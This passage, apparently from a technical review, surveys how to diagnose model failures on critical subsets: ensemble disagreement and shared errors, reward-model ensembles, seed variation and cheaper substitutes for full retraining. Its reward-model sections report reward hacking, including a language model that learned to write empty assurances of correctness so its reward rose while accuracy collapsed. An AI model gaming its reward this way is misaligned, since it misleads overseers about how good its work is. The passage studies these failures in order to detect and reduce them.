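Choosing an ensemble's members for their differences can make it more informative. Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, sampled many equally accurate models, grouped them by which features explained their answers, and built an ensemble from contrasting ones. This raised AUC by up to 0.20 on problems that had many equally good models. They also use disagreement as a measure of risk after deployment, and treat agreement as a sign that new data resemble the training data. This inference is risky because models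 can also agree on inputs unlike any in training.

### Errors that every model shares

No analysis of an ensemble's outputs alone can reveal an error that all its members share. Afrin and Shihab prove this for models that score answers. Let $q$ be an answer's true quality and $e_j$ the error of model $j$, so that its score is $q + e_j$. For any number $h$,

$$q + e_j = (q+h) + (e_j-h)$$

An answer that every model overrates by $h$ therefore gets the same scores as one that really is better by $h$. Only outside evidence, such as a label, can distinguish the two.

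The same reasoning shows what averaging can achieve. Suppose each model's error is the sum of a shared part $c$ and a separate part $u_j$, all independent of one another. With $J$ models,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

Adding models shrinks only the separate part, and disagreement measures only that part. An ensemble can therefore be unanimous and badly wrong.

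Shared errors are common even among models from different companies. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine language models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another. The 1,000 sentence pairs each had labels from 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation $\bar\phi$ of 0.391, which gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

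$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi} = \frac{9}{1+8\times0.391} \approx 2.2$$

With that correlation, adding more models could not raise the figure above about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, they were right 90.9% of the time, so a system that trusted unanimous answers would have accepted 29 wrong ones out of 319. People also disagreed on some of the pairs, so not every departure from the majority label was a clear mistake.

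### Ensembles of reward models

Reward models provide a practical test of these ideas. A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train the language model. Reward hacking occurs when the language model learns to exploit mistakes in the scores, so its reward rises without its answers getting better.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five networks that differed only in their random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and size. Their accuracy on held-out comparisons varied little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 points. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different answers more than half the time. The disagreement persisted in larger reward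 models, with up to 3 billion weights.

The researchers then used the average score of five reward models to pick the best of several summaries. A larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from the original language model:

| Reward used to choose the summary | Share preferred to the original model's summary |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% |
| Five with the same pretraining and different fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
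| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

Repeating the pretraining with different seeds helped more because it made the models' errors less alike. These ensembles also showed the fewest signs of reward hacking during reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself.

Ensembles of reward models did not eliminate reward hacking. After training with such an ensemble, about half of a chatbot's answers were in list form, compared with 8% in the human preference data. Summaries became twice as long in one task, and in another, which rewarded factual accuracy, they became shorter and left out numbers. All five reward models gave higher scores to outputs with these changes, so the average score was higher too. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the outputs far from the preference data, where the reward models all made the same mistake.

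Work from 2026 supports both parts of this result. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a convergence rate for the average of reward models from different training runs, which helps explain why ensembles reduce reward hacking. In an experiment with mathematics problems, Afrin and Shihab found that averaging five scoring models inflated the winning answer's score less than using one did, but raised the share of correct answers by only 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers.

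A small amount of outside information can help more than adding evaluator models. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a language model on school mathematics by rewarding it when an evaluator model judged its answers correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, then collapsed while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write empty assurances that its answer was right. Averaging across four different evaluators made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed. When they gave the evaluator the true answer for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly.

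## A sequence of tests that separates the causes

Most remedies for a failing critical subset require retraining, but some tests that rule out a cause do not, so it makes sense to run those tests first. *Plumbline* (2026) applies this principle to tracing faults in large language model training. At each stage, an AI agent picks the test that could reject the current hypothesis with the fewest resources. It then confirms the cause by rerunning the failed job with one change.

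### The order of tests

1. **Check the labels and the sample size.** Experts review a random sample of the subset's test cases, and the developer computes a confidence interval for the error rate.
2. **Measure the error on the subset's training examples.** This only means running the finished model on data the developer already has.
3. **If that error is high, change how the model trains.** Try another optimizer, longer training and moderate reweighting, one at a time, and keep the model's size fixed.
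4. **If it stays high, enlarge the model.** Search again for a good step size at each new size.
5. **If the training error is low, add examples of the subset.** Retrain with several seeds for each amount of data.
6. **Record which test cases each run gets wrong,** as well as how many.

The first test checks the labels, because wrong labels can produce the same results as other causes in several of the later tests. Wrong labels in the training set can keep the training error high, and wrong labels in the test set can make every run appear to fail on the same cases.

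The second step narrows the search because optimization failures and capacity limits raise the error on training examples, while data scarcity and underspecification usually leave it low. A result in between, such as 15% error on training examples and 30% on new ones, suggests more than one cause. The developer should then improve the fit to the training examples first, because doing so may change the error on new ones.

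The training method comes before model size because a developer can change the optimizer alone, but changing the size also affects how well the optimizer works. Data scarcity and underspecification share a step because the same 15 runs, with five seeds at each of three amounts of data, test for both. The runs show whether the error falls as examples are added and whether runs on the same data differ.

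Before collecting new examples, a developer can count how many the training data already contains. *FailureAtlas* (2025) does this for image generators. It finds combinations of objects and attributes that a generator draws wrongly, and attributes an error to data scarcity if the combination is much rarer in the training data than comparable ones. It also warns that adding data may not fully fix such an error. Rarity suggests that scarcity is the cause but doesn't prove it, because training is also slowest to fit rare cases.

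### Why the list of failures matters

Two training runs with the same score can fail on different cases. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.24 percentage points, but two runs gave different answers to about 5% of the questions on average.

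They also measured how often two runs, A and B, are both right:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[y_i^A = y_i^B = r_i\big]$$

Here $y_i^A$ and $y_i^B$ are the two runs' answers to question $i$, $r_i$ is the right answer, and the bracket equals 1 when all three match. On BoolQ the average was 82.4%, while a single run was right 85.1% of the time.

With three or more runs, it helps to separate the cases that every run gets wrong from those that only some get wrong. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) calls the first set the core. It compared three runs at each of several training-set sizes on 1,000 test items. Eighteen items were in the core at every size, so adding more of the same data did not fix them. Items like these are good candidates for a label audit.

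### Findings and diagnoses

The table gives the main result that points to each cause. The earlier sections describe the remedies for each cause. The last column matters because most of these results have more than one possible explanation.

| Finding | Diagnosis | Remedy | Result that would refute the diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The excess error disappears with corrected labels or more test cases | No real failure | Correct the test set | The error is high on fresh cases with verified labels |
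| Training error on the subset is high, but falls with another optimizer, longer training or reweighting | Optimization failure | Keep the change that worked | The subset improves only when errors on other training examples rise |
| Training error stays high under every reasonable method, but falls in a larger model | Capacity limit | Use a larger model | One run of the small model fits both the subset and the rest |
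| Training error is low, test error is high, and test error falls as subset examples are added | Data scarcity | Collect or simulate varied examples | The error stays flat as varied, independent examples are added |
| Runs have equal held-out error but differ on the subset by more than chance predicts | Underspecification | Add examples or constraints that settle the behaviour, or select a run by stress test | The differences between runs disappear on new cases from the subset |
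| Every run fails on the same cases, and models with better average accuracy do worse on them | Structural conflict | Change the training objective, or give the model better inputs | A model with equally low average error gets these cases right |
| Every run fails on the same cases, but another training method with equal held-out error does not | Consistent bias of the training method | Change the method, or add a constraint | The other method's advantage disappears on new cases |
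| Every run fails on the same cases, and experts given the same inputs cannot determine the answer | Irreducible noise | Add a sensor, or switch to a safe default | Some model reliably gets new cases of this kind right from the same inputs |

A consistent bias of the training method is a form of underspecification that changing the seed doesn't reveal.

### An invented case

Suppose a closed-lane detector has an average error of 2%. It is wrong on 1% of the closed lanes in its training data but on 30% of 400 test cases, each from a different construction zone. These numbers are invented.

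The 95% interval for the test error runs from about 25% to 35%, so a small test sample can't explain the failure. The low training error makes optimization failure and limited capacity unlikely. A developer who stopped here would probably diagnose data scarcity and start collecting pictures.

The developer trains ten models with different seeds. All have an average error close to 2% and a training error on the subset close to 1%, but their test errors on the subset range from 12% to 48%, with a mean of 30%. The noise formula from "Do differences between runs reflect the models or the test?" gives a standard deviation of about 2 points for equally good runs, so the best and worst of ten would typically differ by about 6 points. These differ by 36 points, so the training data do not fully determine the model's behaviour.

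The list of failures adds something that the error rates alone would have hidden:

| Test cases | Number of cases | Mistakes in an average run | Mistakes in the best run | Mistakes in the worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in all ten runs | 32 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Wrong in some runs | 208 | 88 | 16 | 160 |
| Right in all ten runs | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 400 | 120 (30%) | 48 (12%) | 192 (48%) |

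If every case had a 30% chance of failing in each run, independently of the other runs, the expected number of cases that fail in all ten would be 400 × 0.3¹⁰, or about 0.002. The 32 shared failures therefore need a separate explanation. Underspecification accounts for most of the mistakes in an average run, but two thirds of the mistakes in the best run are shared. Neither picking the best seed nor taking a majority vote would correct those 32 cases.

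Ten failures in ten runs don't prove that a case will always fail. If a case fails in a share $p$ of runs, the chance of ten failures in ten runs is $p^{10}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.74. Some of the 32 cases might therefore succeed in as many as a quarter of new runs.

The experts should first review the 32 cases and a random sample of the other cases, because a label may be wrong when every run's prediction differs from it. Suppose they find that 12 of the 32 labels are wrong because the lanes were open, and find no wrong labels in the sample. Every run then has 12 fewer mistakes, so the range becomes 9% to 45%. It is still 36 points wide, because an apparent mistake shared by every run can't cause differences between runs.

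That leaves 20 real failures. Suppose most of them show barriers at night, and the training data contain only six such pictures. The developer adds 200 more, from different zones, and trains ten new models. If the new models get most of the 20 cases right, data scarcity was probably the cause. If all ten models still get them wrong, the developer has to consider the other explanations for shared failures.

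The new pictures may not help much with the 208 cases on which the runs disagreed. If those cases show arrow boards without cones, the developer needs pictures in which one appears without the other, as described under "Remedies when the training data leave the behaviour open".

The final test should use new construction zones, because the original 400 cases have guided the choice of training data and results on them may not hold elsewhere. When Adu Bonsu's study ranked groups of intensive-care patients by how much the models' performance differed, the ranking on validation data had a correlation of only 0.03 with the ranking on test data.

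### When causes interact

The causes can interact. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that whether changing the seed mattered depended on both the amount of data and the size of the model. They took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and trained each model further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture.

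| Model | Share of multiple-choice questions in the data | Results of the 80 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 5% | Most near 0% accuracy |
| 0.5 billion weights | 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| 0.5 billion weights | Over 20% | All around 25% or more |
| 1.5 billion weights | 10% | All around 25% or more |

Guessing would give 25%, and the runs near 0% had failed to learn the answer format. Either more data or a larger model would have removed the split, though a developer who saw only the second row might diagnose underspecification. In such cases, finding the change that raises the share of good runs with the fewest resources is more useful than looking for a single cause.

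Another of their experiments shows that a low training error doesn't always rule out a lack of capacity. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit ones. Networks with one layer made no errors on the lengths they were trained on but failed on the longer numbers, even when made wider. Some runs with three layers succeeded, and the share that did rose gradually as the networks got larger from there. The one-layer networks had enough capacity to fit the training data, but apparently not enough to learn the method that works at any length. If every run of a small model fails in the same way, it's worth trying a larger one even when the training error is low.

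Tests of model size can also mislead because the best step size changes with the size of the model. *Function-Space Learning Rates* (2025) found that the best step size shifted significantly as networks grew wider under standard practice. For one type of network, deeper versions reached a worse loss even at their best step size, because their training became unstable at smaller step sizes than in shallower versions. A developer who saw this might wrongly conclude that extra capacity doesn't help. A developer could also wrongly credit extra capacity for an improvement if the old step size happens to suit the larger model better than the small one.

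### When every run fails on the same cases

If a failure persists across seeds, it is tempting to conclude that the model has a basic flaw. Raynal, Slangen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Explanatory Insufficiency in Learned Representations*, warn against this. They describe a classifier with 95% accuracy that keeps making mistakes on one small subgroup, even after retraining with new seeds, and give four possible explanations:

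- The subgroup's labels are noisier, or someone measured them differently.
- The subgroup differs from the cases in the training data.
- The inputs omit something that affects the answer.
- The model's internal representation merges cases that it needs to keep apart.

To choose between the explanations, they recommend a test whose result would differ depending on which one is correct. In their example, the developer obtains independently verified labels, measures the missing information and compares the current model with one that has a richer representation. If the failure persists after the first two steps and only the richer representation fixes it, it becomes more likely that the current model's representation is the cause.

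Their other example is a model whose errors rise after someone replaces a sensor. Recalibrating the sensor removes the extra errors, so the model needs no change. Both examples are thought experiments, and the researchers report no data. Their list is a useful set of possibilities to check, but it is not evidence of how common each one is.

The list should also include structural conflict and a consistent bias of the training method. *Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a study of financial time series, treats the choice of optimizer as an implicit assumption about which solution is right. Training with ten seeds and the same optimizer builds that same assumption into every run.

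To help separate these two, the developer can look for a model that gets the difficult cases right without a higher average error. They can change the optimizer or the pretraining, or train several models to use different features. If they find such a model, there is no structural conflict. If they don't, a conflict becomes more plausible, but the search may have missed the right model.

Sometimes no practical test can distinguish between the remaining explanations. Raynal and colleagues sensibly treat "non-determined" as a legitimate result. A developer can limit the harm without knowing the cause, for example by making the car slow down whenever it may be entering a construction zone.

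### When full retraining is too expensive

Ten training runs are affordable for a small detector but not for a large language model. *Pythia* (2023) estimated that training its whole family of models, the largest of which has 12 billion weights, with 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and its developers decided against it. Several cheaper substitutes exist, but each leaves out some of the variation between runs.

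**Fine-tuning with several seeds** repeats only the last stage of training, which can be enough to reveal a safety problem. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), fine-tuning made every model tested more harmful, but the harmfulness score of one small Llama model ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed.

Varying only the fine-tuning seed doesn't reveal differences that arise in pretraining. For *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) pretrained BERT 25 times and fine-tuned each copy five times. On the HANS sentence pairs where the word-overlap rule fails, two models disagreed on 11.7% of answers when they shared the same pretraining and 18.1% when they didn't. Varying the fine-tuning seed alone would have shown about two thirds of the disagreement. Accuracy on these pairs varied by nearly 20 points depending on the pretraining seed.

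A developer could also restart training from a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through, and change the data order from there. But much of the variation may already be fixed by then. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that changing a single weight at the start of training could make an image classifier end up in a different basin of the loss. The same kind of change made after only 0.5% of training had much less effect. Pretrained image models were also more stable during fine-tuning than new ones, but more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable during fine-tuning.

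Replacing the top layers with random weights, as Zhao and colleagues did, adds more variation than ordinary fine-tuning but keeps whatever the lower layers learned. It can also damage the model, and their further training did not fully restore its original ability.

**Training smaller models.** Full retraining is practical for small models, but they may exaggerate the effect of the seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models with 14 million to 410 million weights. Across seeds, the larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training, while the smallest models' predictions ended about as different as they had begun. For rare words, predictions differed more between seeds at the end of training than before it began. Small models may also lack the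 capacity to learn the rare cases. Training at several sizes shows whether disagreement on the subset shrinks as models grow, but extrapolating that trend to a much larger model is risky.

**Comparing checkpoints.** Comparing checkpoints from a single run requires no extra training. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 language models with a billion weights each, varying the starting weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated most across a run's last checkpoints also tended to vary most between runs. This fluctuation explained 82% of the variation between benchmarks in how much the starting weights affected scores, and 86% for data order. Comparing checkpoints therefore helps a developer identify unreliable benchmarks, but it doesn't show which cases another run would get wrong.

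Checkpoints from one run can be a better substitute for separate runs when the data order causes most of the variation. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained small networks on census data for 300 passes. The gap in error rate between men and women varied about as much across the last 200 passes of one run as across 200 separate runs. The most recent batches largely determined the gap, so each pass worked almost like a new run. Large language models usually see most of their training text only once or a few times, so the result may not apply to them.

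In other cases, checkpoints from one run agree with each other far more than separate runs do. Van der Wal and colleagues found that late checkpoints of their language models increasingly agreed with the final model, while agreement between seeds stayed moderate. In the extreme example of the arrow board and the cones, a run that will drive into the closed lane gives the wrong answer at every checkpoint. A developer who looked only at those checkpoints would see a consistent failure and might never suspect that another seed would avoid it.

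If there is money for only a few full runs, they are best used to repeat the experiment on which the diagnosis most depends. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), which studied language models first trained on synthetic data, used a single run for most experiments but repeated its most important comparison, at 3 billion weights, with three seeds. The average effect on each category of practical task had the same sign across seeds. The effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested either a loss or a gain.
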